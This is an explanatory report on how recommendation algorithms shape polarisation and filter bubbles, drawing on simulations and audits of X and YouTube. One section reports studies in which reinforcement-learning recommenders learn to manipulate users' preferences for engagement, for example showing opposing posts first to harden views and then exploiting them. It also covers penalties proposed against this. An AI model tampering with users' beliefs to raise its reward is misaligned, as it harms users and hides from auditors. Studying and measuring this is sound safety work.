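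1. The system recommends one creator to each user, favouring high affinity. A sensitivity setting controls how strongly. With affinities of 0.8 and −0.2, the better match is 2.7 times as likely to appear at a sensitivity of 1, and 148 times as likely at 5. At 0 the feed is random.
2. The user's taste turns towards a creator they like or away from one they dislike, as before, but the reaction need not be proportional to the affinity.
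3. Each creator's style turns towards the users who saw the content and liked it, and away from those who saw it and disliked it.

The third step represents creators who want good ratings from the users the system sends them. For example, a comedian whose viewers mostly enjoy political jokes tells more of them and drops material that appeals to the viewers who complained.

Lin and colleagues prove that these dynamics must polarise if the following conditions hold:

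- every creator always has at least some fixed chance, p₀ > 0, of reaching every user;
- users react with at least a minimum strength L to anything they like or dislike at all;
- creators react equally strongly to every like and dislike, however mild;
- the users' step size is below ½, and the creators' step size is at most L/2 times the users'.

Then, from almost any starting point and with any number of topics, all users and creators end up arbitrarily close to either a single direction or one of two exactly opposite directions. The theorem therefore allows both complete agreement and a split into two opposing camps, and does not determine which will occur.

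The proof relies on the process being unable to leave such a state. The process can reach one from nearly every other state through some finite series of recommendations. Because every recommendation is always possible, that series has a positive probability and will happen given unlimited time. The argument gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. With 50 creators, 100 users and a sensitivity of 1, the proof guarantees only a probability of about 1 in 10²⁵⁷ for one particular round of recommendations.

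Polarisation came far sooner in simulations. Lin and colleagues simulated that population for 1,000 rounds with ten dimensions of taste. Nearly every run polarised, even though the users' reactions had no minimum strength and the creators' steps were larger than the theorem allows. Holding some of the users' characteristics fixed reduced polarisation, much as the anchor does in the model by Rossi and colleagues.

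### Why more variety can leave less of it

In this model, exploration guarantees the theorem's first condition, so it cannot prevent polarisation. Re-ranking a feed to reward variety does not help either, since every creator still has some chance of reaching every user. These measures fail because broad exposure gives all creators much the same audience, so they adapt in similar directions. Users keep seeing content they dislike and move further away from it each time.

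In simulations with a sensitivity of 1, the population ended as two opposite camps of roughly equal size. But the users were not in filter bubbles, since by the model's formula about 12 per cent of what each person saw came from the other camp.

The measures that helped were ones that platforms use to save computing time or improve relevance. Under top-k truncation, the system recommends only from the k creators closest to each user. Lin and colleagues prove that n creators can then remain in n/k separate clusters (rounded down), so 50 creators with k = 5 can remain in ten clusters. Simulations at a sensitivity of 1 suggest that the system will reach such a state, but Lin and colleagues do not prove it.

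| Creators each user could see, out of 50 | Variety within one user's feed | Alignment among creators |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Alignment is the average affinity between creators, ignoring signs, so 1 means that all of them point in the same or exactly opposite directions. Fifty directions drawn at random in ten dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.27. Showing each user only the single closest creator therefore preserved roughly the variety that creators had at the start. This avoids polarisation across the population but puts every user in a filter bubble, because each feed loses almost all its variety.

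A similar remedy is to hide every creator whose affinity with the user falls below a threshold. In the simulations, a threshold of zero, which hides only content the user would dislike, still led to severe polarisation. A threshold of 0.707, which hides anything more than 45 degrees from the user's taste, worked better.

Some common measures of diversity would not detect this polarisation. When Lin and colleagues started the simulation from MovieLens ratings and rewarded variety more strongly, the average distance between creators rose, and so did their alignment. They attribute this to the two camps becoming more equal in size. If 90 per cent of creators point one way and 10 per cent the other, the average distance between them is 0.36. With an even split it is 1.0, although there are still only two kinds of content.

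This population polarised faster when its feed was less personalised. A random feed is the least personalised of all, so algorithmic polarisation measured against it is negative over the period simulated. This result depends on users being repelled by content they dislike. If opposing content instead made them slightly more moderate, hiding it would remove an influence that keeps their opinions closer together.

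### Friends, follows and reposts

Users on social media also choose whose posts they receive. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 people who each follow about 15 others and get ten recommended posts per round. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Each person's opinion moves towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of it, and they ignore the rest. With some probability they also unfollow an account they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

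When people can change both their opinions and whom they follow, echo chambers can form in two ways. Opinions may split first, and people then sort themselves into separate networks. Or people may sort themselves while their opinions are still spread out, and the opinions split later. Which order occurs depends mainly on whether people change their minds faster than they change whom they follow.

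The type of recommendation matters most when the two speeds are similar. Content-based recommendation, which picks posts closest to the user's opinion, pushed the population towards sorting first. Link-based recommendation, which picks posts by people with many of the same contacts, more often let opinions split first. Where sorting came first, content-based recommendation brought the average unfollowing forward by 32 per cent and left the final network with 7 per cent more closed triangles than link-based recommendation did. (In a closed triangle, one person follows two others, one of whom follows the other.) In populations that ended in agreement, however, content-based recommendation tended to avoid temporary polarisation on the way.

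Reposting affected the outcome more. Populations that sorted first nearly always reached consensus without reposting, but a considerable share stayed polarised with it, and unfollowing became 34 per cent more frequent. One reason is that a repost carries someone else's opinion. Suppose Ben's opinion is 0 and he follows Carla, whose opinion of 0.4 is within his tolerance. Carla reposts something from a user at 0.8, which is within her tolerance but too far from Ben's opinion. He may then unfollow Carla, even though he would have accepted her own posts.

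Both routes also appeared when recommendations were random. Zhao and colleagues calculated the forces acting on opinions in several idealised networks and found them almost identical under all three recommendation methods, because they depended mostly on how opinions were already distributed. In this model, people's own following and unfollowing are enough to produce echo chambers, and the recommender mainly affects how they form and how closed they become.

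Larooij and Törnberg reached a similar result in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) with agents run by language models instead of equations. The agents could post, repost and follow one another on a bare platform with no personalised recommendation algorithm, and partisan echo chambers still formed. The method is useful because nobody wrote a rule for how far opinions should move after each post. But, as with the simulated users in *SimUSER*, the agents may have been reproducing a pattern from their language model's training text.

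### A neutral post that everyone sees

If sorting by similarity divides people, a platform could show everyone the same popular content instead. In the simulations by Davidson and Ye, the feed scores each item as

score = (1 − ω) × (this user's past likes and watching) + ω × (the item's share of everyone's recent likes)

With 11 positions available between −1 and 1, polarisation rose when the weight on popularity, ω, was below 0.5. When ω was above 0.5, polarisation fell below its starting level. One item, usually neutral or nearly neutral, then received most of the likes, and opinions gathered around it.

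Neutral content has an advantage because of the rule for likes. Under Davidson and Ye's formulas, users will probably like an item if it is within about 0.7 of their own opinion. An item at 0 is therefore likely to appeal to users between −0.7 and 0.7, while an item at 1 is likely to appeal only to those above 0.3. The first range is twice as wide. Under the same rule, users rarely like items they strongly disagree with, so an item cannot go viral by provoking outrage on the other side. A platform that counted angry replies as engagement could promote different content.

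If there is no neutral item, the population gathers around one with a slight lean. If the system counts likes over a longer period, it must give popularity more weight before any item goes viral. Davidson and Ye also note that, because the system pools everybody's likes, only one item could go viral at a time, except when the feed had just two items to offer. They suggest that collaborative filtering could allow a different item to go viral in each group of similar users. In Bellina's model, the same popularity effect produces consensus when the system pools everyone's choices and separate camps when it mostly pools the choices of similar people.

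### Recommending what the neighbourhood thinks

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, tested a feed between a personal one and a shared one. They kept the adapting creators from Lin's model, but gave users and creators anchors and let users influence their contacts. The system averages the opinions of a user and everyone within d steps in the social network. It offers the five creators closest to that average, and the user picks one, usually a close match. At d = 0 the average is just the user's own opinion. If a user at 0.8 has two contacts at 0.2 and 0.4, then at d = 1 the system offers the creators closest to 0.47.

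In a simulated network of 600 users and 50 creators, the personal feed produced distinct clusters around creators. At d = 6, where d is the number of steps through the social network, clustering fell, but satisfaction also fell a lot. At d = 3, most of the reduction in clustering remained and satisfaction stayed high. Some loss is unavoidable because Schüepp and colleagues define satisfaction as how close the content is to the user's opinion. The best d would probably differ on a real platform, where three steps from someone with 200 friends could include up to eight million people.

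The method works because users in this model move towards whatever they see, so recommendations from a mixed neighbourhood pull them towards people in other clusters. If users moved away from content they disliked, as in Lin's model, some of those recommendations would push them further from people in other clusters.

Using social information in recommendations can also increase polarisation. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) blended each user's interests with those of their direct contacts, using data from the product-review sites Ciao and Epinions. On Ciao, giving contacts more weight made each user's recommendations more varied, but it also made connected users more alike and increased polarisation across the population. They measured polarisation by how much the distances between pairs of users varied. Their concluding discussion presents social information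 as a remedy for both narrowing and homogenisation, but the Ciao results support only the claim about narrowing.

The difference probably comes from how far the averaging reaches. Direct contacts tend to belong to the same community, so blending their interests draws each community together without closing the gaps between communities. An average over three steps is more likely to include people from other communities. Unlike Tang's users, Schüepp's also have anchors that hold them near their starting opinions.

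Tang and colleagues also tested re-ranking for variety, which increased the variety of recommended categories by 15 per cent on Ciao and 7 per cent on Epinions but had no statistically clear effect on polarisation on either. This result, from a model where the content never changes, supports Lin's distinction between a varied feed and a varied population.

### The balance of likes and dislikes

Most of these systems respond mainly to signs of approval. Piao and colleagues (2023) studied how the balance between positive and negative feedback affects information cocoons, their term for what this report calls filter bubbles. According to Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, they analysed more than 500 million records from a video dataset and Microsoft News, then built a model to reproduce the narrowing they saw.

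The model has three states: a diverse feed, a partial cocoon and a deep cocoon. Matching content to what a user has already seen moves the system towards a cocoon, and learning from positive feedback strengthens this effect. A user who starts with celebrities, sports and animals may end up with only one or two of these topics. Negative feedback and random exploration move the system back towards a diverse feed. The system changes state abruptly, so a small shift in the balance between these forces can have a large effect near a threshold but very little elsewhere.

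Tang and colleagues tried the idea in their own model by giving dislikes a weight of 1.02 and likes a weight of 0.98. The variety of recommended categories rose by about 6 per cent on both datasets, while accuracy fell by 2 to 3 per cent. Polarisation also fell, by 5 per cent on Ciao and 1 per cent on Epinions.

Here the system treats a thumbs-down as a request to stop repeating a topic, whereas aversion in Lin's model drives people apart by moving their tastes away from the content. A single dislike could have both effects. Yong Li, who led the research at Tsinghua, doubts that individuals can easily get out of a cocoon by themselves and calls for government regulation.

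### What ranking teaches people to post

Lin's model of content creators is a mathematical version of an argument that has since been made about real platforms. The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that researchers focus too much on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, so people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on the platform as a whole even if short experiments find small or mixed effects on readers' opinions.

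If this is right, comparing users with ranked and chronological feeds on the same platform underestimates the effect of ranking, because even the chronological feed contains posts from people who have adapted to ranking. Suppose hostile posts made up 10 per cent of all posts before a platform introduced engagement ranking and 20 per cent afterwards. Users with a chronological feed now see 20 per cent hostile posts, and users with a ranked feed see 25 per cent. An experiment that switched people between the two feeds would measure a difference of 5 percentage points, although ranking has raised the ranked users' exposure by 15 points.

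Independent evidence supports the claim that people learn from rewards. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review evidence that users quickly learn which posts attract likes, and that sharing attention-grabbing material can become a habit even when the material is inaccurate. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio present an economic model in which users' behaviour and an item's visibility affect each other. Giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation in this model.

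It is less certain that people become more polarised when creators adapt what they post. Much of this work is about misinformation, which is not always partisan. The direction of the effect also depends on whom creators try to please. In Lin's model, creators who see only a narrow audience stay different from each other, while those with a broad audience end up in one or two camps. In Davidson and Ye's model, the most popular content is moderate, so creators who copied it would presumably become more moderate. To settle the question, researchers would have to track what the same people post before and after a change in ranking, or compare whole communities that use different feeds.

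### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from how their simulated people react to content they dislike. If their opinions move away from it, exposure to everyone drives camps apart, and a narrow feed preserves the variety of opinions in the population. If they ignore it or move towards it, contact between camps keeps the population from splitting, and selection by similarity weakens that contact. The models also differ in whose choices the recommendation system pools, and in whether people can change their contacts or creators can change their content.

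Few of these models include retraining. The models by Sîrbu, Lin, Schüepp, Zhao and their respective colleagues give the system direct knowledge of users' opinions, so their results are about selecting by similarity rather than learning from clicks.

| Model | How people react to what they see | What the system favours | Who or what else adapts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sîrbu and colleagues | Compromise with nearby opinions, ignore distant ones | Contact between similar people | Nothing | Groups that would have merged stay apart |
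| Bellina and colleagues | Click in line with past clicks, with no tastes of their own | Items chosen by similar users | Nothing | Disorder, consensus or separate camps, depending on two settings |
| Lin and colleagues | Turn towards what they like, away from what they dislike | Creators close to the user's taste | Creators follow their audience | One or two camps if everyone can see everything; more variety if feeds are narrow |
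| Zhao and colleagues | Move towards nearby opinions, ignore distant ones | Similar posts, shared contacts or random posts | Users change whom they follow | Echo chambers or consensus under all three; the method affects the route |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Language models decide | No personalised ranking | Agents change whom they follow | Partisan echo chambers |
| Davidson and Ye | Move towards what they watch, with an anchor | A mix of personal history and overall popularity | Nothing | Less polarisation if popularity dominates and neutral content exists |
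| Schüepp and colleagues | Move towards content and contacts, with an anchor | Content near the average of a wide neighbourhood | Creators follow their audience | Fewer clusters, some loss of satisfaction |
| Tang and colleagues | Like what matches their interests, which then grow stronger | Content near the interests of the user and direct contacts | Nothing | Contacts grow alike while the population polarises |
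| Piao and colleagues | Give positive or negative feedback | Content similar to what the user has seen | Nothing | Narrow feeds if positive feedback dominates, varied ones if negative feedback and exploration are strong enough |

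## When the system is rewarded for changing its users

In most of the models so far, a feed changes people as a side effect. The feed in Rossi's model would choose the same articles from the same click counts even if headlines persuaded nobody. But a system trained to maximise engagement over weeks or months can increase that engagement by making people easier to predict or to please, even if no engineer intended this.

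### One click now or more clicks later

Suppose a news app shows a reader two screens in a row, each with either a neutral report or a partisan column. The reader clicks on the report 30 per cent of the time. They click on the column 25 per cent of the time at first, but seeing it once raises that to 45 per cent.

| First screen | Second screen | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral report | Neutral report | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
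| Partisan column | Partisan column | 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70 |

A greedy system, which maximises only the next click, starts with the report, while one that maximises total clicks starts with the column. Engineers weight the second click by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The system starts with the column if 0.25 + 0.45γ exceeds 0.30 + 0.30γ, that is, when γ is above one third.

Developers usually train the second kind of system by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, records the rewards and learns a rule, called a policy, for what to do in each situation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender trained this way might learn to alter its users' interests.

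The first column may only have revealed a taste the reader already had, so a system that gives up a click is not necessarily manipulating the reader.

### Hidden incentives

Three papers published between 2020 and 2022 studied this worry with experiments. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by getting better at predicting, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the system does not act on it, and they looked for changes in training that would make the system do so.

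In one test, a program plays a game against its own past choices. In each round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating but lowers the next round's score by a full point. After a cooperative round, defecting twice earns ½ − ½ = 0, while cooperating and then defecting earns 0 + ½ = ½. A program trained only on the current round's score should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

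Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was trained on the current round alone. The selection favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without such selection, Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the test. With γ set to zero, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Setting a short horizon therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

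They also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. An audience can become uniform because some people leave, and someone reading the platform's records could easily mistake this for people changing their minds.

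As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the game but not in the recommender. Because they had built the drift in interests into the recommender, the experiment shows that a training method can speed up drift, but it doesn't show that real readers drift.

### Provoking users before pleasing them

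In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) compare the policy a system learns with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. The system exploits tampering if the two policies differ in at least one situation. By this test, the feed in Rossi's model distorts opinions without tampering, because it follows the same rule whether or not recommendations affect preferences.

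In one simulation, a Q-learning system recommends 30 posts to a user, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It trains on five kinds of user. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Each right-wing post raises this user's later click rate on left-wing posts, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

Suppose each right-wing post a user sees multiplies their chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. Showing one in place of a left-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and adds 0.04 to the expected clicks on each later left-wing post. The swap increases total expected clicks if at least eight left-wing posts follow, so a system that maximises only immediate clicks would never make it, but one planning 30 steps ahead might.

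The trained system did something similar. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users and left the centrist alone. The same pattern appeared with users it was not trained on. An auditor checking for filter bubbles during the second quarter would have found users seeing many posts from the opposing side.

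Tampering brought little extra reward. A simple system that chose at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best-performing source earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the harmful policy even though a less harmful one earned nearly as much. The result also suggests that a platform in this simulated world could avoid tampering without losing much reward.

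The result depends on the assumption that opposing posts harden people's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research showing that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation among social media users, but they simplified it heavily. If opposing posts softened views instead, showing users posts they rarely click on would not increase the system's reward.

One possible remedy is to reward the system for the engagement that a fixed model of the user's tastes predicts, so that changing the user would not increase the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this would fail someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed, because it would keep serving their old tastes.

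### Estimating the shift before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose testing for such changes before a feed goes live. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer how users' tastes change, then use it to simulate the same users with a new recommender. They compare the resulting tastes with the users' initial tastes and with the tastes the users would have developed with a random feed. The second comparison uses a counterfactual feed, as does the definition of algorithmic polarisation.

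They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly in some regions of the circle, which makes them easier to serve there. The table shows the total value of the items that users chose, measured against three sets of tastes and averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

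| System | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Greedy, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system achieved 31 per cent more engagement than the greedy one by driving users' tastes towards one spot. The items users chose were worth nothing when judged by their initial tastes. The greedy system pushed tastes the same way, but less strongly.

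Penalising departures from the two benchmarks largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-run system lost about 30 per cent, which a platform might not accept. The greedy system gained engagement under the penalty, though they call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised one would do. For an unpenalised long-run system trained on the model, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 across the three measures, while the true score was 3.36, so a company relying on the estimate would have underestimated the harm.

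Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The method also requires a rule for how tastes lead to choices, which nobody knows exactly for real people. A random feed is also a debatable standard for natural change. Someone who discovers jazz through good recommendations may end up with tastes as far from those a random feed would have produced as someone whom a feed has radicalised. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes, but they do not want a feed that keeps tastes fixed.

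### How the objective decides the outcome

The objective that Mariano and Frasca give their feed also penalises departures from where opinions would settle without it. Their limit on the engagement reward becomes clearer in a small case, based on one of the examples in Mariano and Frasca's March 2026 paper. A user has the same opinion x on two linked topics, and u is the position of the recommended content. With a link of strength 0.2, the opinion changes at the rate u − 1.8x. The feed minimises a cost, which for each topic is

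cost = 6.25x² − w·x·u + u²

Here 6.25 is the combined penalty on extreme opinions and departures, w is the reward for engagement, and the penalty on strong recommendations is 1. At w = 5, the cost equals (u − 2.5x)², which is zero whenever the feed recommends content 2.5 times as extreme as the user's opinion, however extreme that opinion is. Under such recommendations, the opinion doubles about once per unit of time.

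At w = 4, the cost is (u − 2x)² + 2.25x², so an extreme opinion always costs something. A greedy system ignores this, because nothing it recommends can change x at that instant. A far-sighted system, which minimises the total cost over time, takes it into account. Solving the equations for both gives:

| Engagement reward w | Greedy system recommends | Opinion | Far-sighted system recommends | Opinion |
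|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5x | Fades | −0.2x | Fades |
| 4 | 2.0x | Grows | 0.3x | Fades |
| 4.99 | 2.5x | Grows | 1.1x | Fades |
| 5 | 2.5x | Grows | 2.5x | Grows |

A long horizon is therefore not harmful in itself. In the simulations by Carroll and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the unpenalised far-sighted systems did harm because their objective contained only engagement. Here the objective also penalises extremes, and the far-sighted system is the safer of the two until w reaches 5, when its behaviour changes abruptly. A real platform would struggle to find that limit, because it would have to estimate opinions and influences that are known in the model.

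In their July paper, Mariano and Frasca add a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion, but this may not change the limit. The penalty discourages provocation, but it also favours agreement, much as the engagement reward does. If all users and topics have the same weights, and the penalty on strong recommendations equals the other two original penalties combined, the new penalty leaves the limit unchanged. The simulated network in their September follow-up uses an engagement weight of 0.6, well below the limit of about 2.9 set by the condition, so the simulation does not test what happens as a platform raises the weight.

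The simpler feed in the May 2026 tutorial by De Pasquale and colleagues drives the opinions of its two groups of users to opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. When a fifth of recommendations are random, opinions fluctuate instead and the gap between the groups is smaller.

The gap is still large, however. Content for a user who stays in the upper half averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and content for one who stays in the lower half averages 0.1. Each user's opinion settles around the average of their content, so the gap is about 0.8, four times the initial 0.2.

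De Pasquale and colleagues measure engagement as the user's opinion multiplied by the position of the content. A feed that maximised this product would show everyone content at 1, including people who start at 0.4, and would lead the whole population to agree. The split comes from the rule that matches content to each user's side, not from maximising the product.

### What deployed feeds optimise

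Published accounts differ on how widely platforms use long-run objectives. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had significantly improved real-world performance at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere. Kasirzadeh and Evans state that Facebook has begun using reinforcement learning, but one of the two Facebook papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product, not how to rank a feed. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues described these methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, and noted that sparse data and delayed feedback make long-term outcomes hard to optimise. None of the three papers gives a count of live systems, but all of these accounts could be true if a few large companies use reinforcement learning for some tasks.

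The code that X released pursues a short-run objective, scoring each post by the reactions it is likely to get. But the company sets the weights separately, and it could choose them by testing which version of the feed keeps people coming back. If each user stays on one version for weeks, the test results will include the effects of any changes that version causes in its users. By choosing a version based on those results, the company would be selecting for a long-run objective that isn't in the ranking code, much as the selection between copies did in Krueger's experiments. This is an inference from simulations, and whether it happens depends on how platforms run their tests.

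Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, and the experiments described here all use simulated users or none at all. Applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition to a live feed would require retraining it on people whom recommendations cannot change, who exist only in simulations. A platform could get closer to measuring this influence by giving one group a feed optimised for the next click and another group a feed optimised for the long run, then surveying both groups' opinions outside the app.

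## What live platforms learn from users and then show them

People outside a platform cannot retrain its recommendation algorithm, but they can record what it shows and compare that with a baseline, such as the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. This kind of study, called an audit, measures what users are shown, but only field experiments can show how that affects their opinions. In most models of feedback between users and algorithms, the feed learns to show people more of what they agree with. Audits of X have found that its feed also promotes posts that many of its users object to.

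### Posts that conflict with users' values

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A browser extension recorded their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. The labels are somewhat uncertain because readers disagree about which values a post expresses, and the earlier methods paper, *Whose Values?* (2025), treats this as partly subjective.

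Among posts from accounts that users followed, Epstein and colleagues estimated whether posts expressing each value were more or less likely than others to reach the For You feed. Posts about tradition, security and obeying rules were more likely to reach it, while posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and protecting nature were less likely.

They then used a rank correlation to compare a person's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed promoted them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a user might rank caring first, followed by nature, tradition and security. If the feed promotes security most, followed by tradition, caring and nature, the correlation is −0.8.

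The actual average was −0.15, so the feed leaned slightly against users' values. The table gives the correlations with users' values for each party.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from the accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the For You feed promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
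| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm favoured posts from those accounts that matched those values less well. Users did not fully notice this. On average, both Democrats and Republicans believed that the feed promoted values slightly in line with their own.

### How angry replies could train a feed

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found this only for Democrats' replies, which went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values.

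Epstein and colleagues propose that the feed's algorithm learns from these replies. Suppose a Democrat replies angrily to a post calling for stricter border controls. The system then predicts that this person will reply to similar posts and shows more of them, which gives the person more to argue with. The prediction is correct, but the system doesn't distinguish an argument from a friendly exchange.

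Replies made up 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement. But if each reply counted as 27 likes, the weight reported for 2023, and every other action counted as one, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total.

The direct evidence for the loop is thin. It comes from 961 value-labelled likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of these were replies, the comparison between Democrats and Republicans depends on about 65 replies. The study also did not test whether people who replied to a post then saw more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

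The gap between the parties could arise even if the algorithm did not learn from each person's own behaviour. The study appears to compare each person's values with a single list of promoted values, estimated across all participants. A feed that promoted tradition and security equally to everyone would then look less aligned with Democrats' values if Democrats rank those two lower. Across X, likes, reposts and replies also went to posts closer to Republicans' values, and a system that learns from everyone's behaviour would learn this pattern. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein suggested that X might have more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats might respond more often to posts they disagree with, but did not want to speculate further.

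### What X has changed since

In a response quoted in the same article, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had favoured replies but said that it no longer did. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get attention, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. In July 2026 X multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude.

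This admission is important because X, unlike the researchers, could change the weight and observe the result. But 404 Media quotes no data behind the claimed fall, and Epstein's 2024 data cannot be used to test it. In the same month, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported a related change that boosts people's replies under their friends' posts.

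Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of more recent releases of X's code, gives weights that were missing from the version Bekavac and Mayer audited. A predicted like earns 0.708 points, and a predicted reply between people who follow each other earns 20. If the 20 points include the fifteenfold boost, a predicted reply to a stranger earns about 1.3 points, slightly less than two likes. X has also written code that would remove the reply points from posts that fish for replies, but Mick could not confirm that the company has switched it on.

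### Divisive posts and stated preferences

Hostile posts get a lot of engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people are substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. This engagement alone does not show that an algorithm promotes such posts, because users might see many of them by following accounts that write them.

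Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two selections of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

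The tweets picked by the algorithm were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and expressed more hostility towards political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The largest difference was in anger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent if both were political. Users also reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's picks, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. These were immediate reactions to single tweets and may not last.

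Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. For political content, then, what kept people engaged differed from what they said they wanted.

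A feed could instead rank posts by these stated preferences. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets this way, the top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore be calmer but also closer to a filter bubble. The Stanford team has built a browser extension for ranking posts by values, an approach in which Epstein sees a similar risk.

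The narrowing toward the reader's own side may be avoidable. Many tweets had tied scores, and when Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, hostility fell and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find more posts from opponents that are civil.

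### Why audits of YouTube found extremes that viewers seldom reached

Concern about YouTube focused on "rabbit holes", chains of recommendations that lead from ordinary videos to extreme ones. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, describes an early audit that mapped YouTube's recommendations and found routes from milder "alt-lite" channels to "alt-right" ones. Later audits used sock puppets, accounts that researchers operate to imitate users. Haroon and colleagues (2023) gave sock puppets left-wing or right-wing viewing histories and tracked what YouTube recommended next. According to *AutoLike* (2025), they trained thousands of these accounts.

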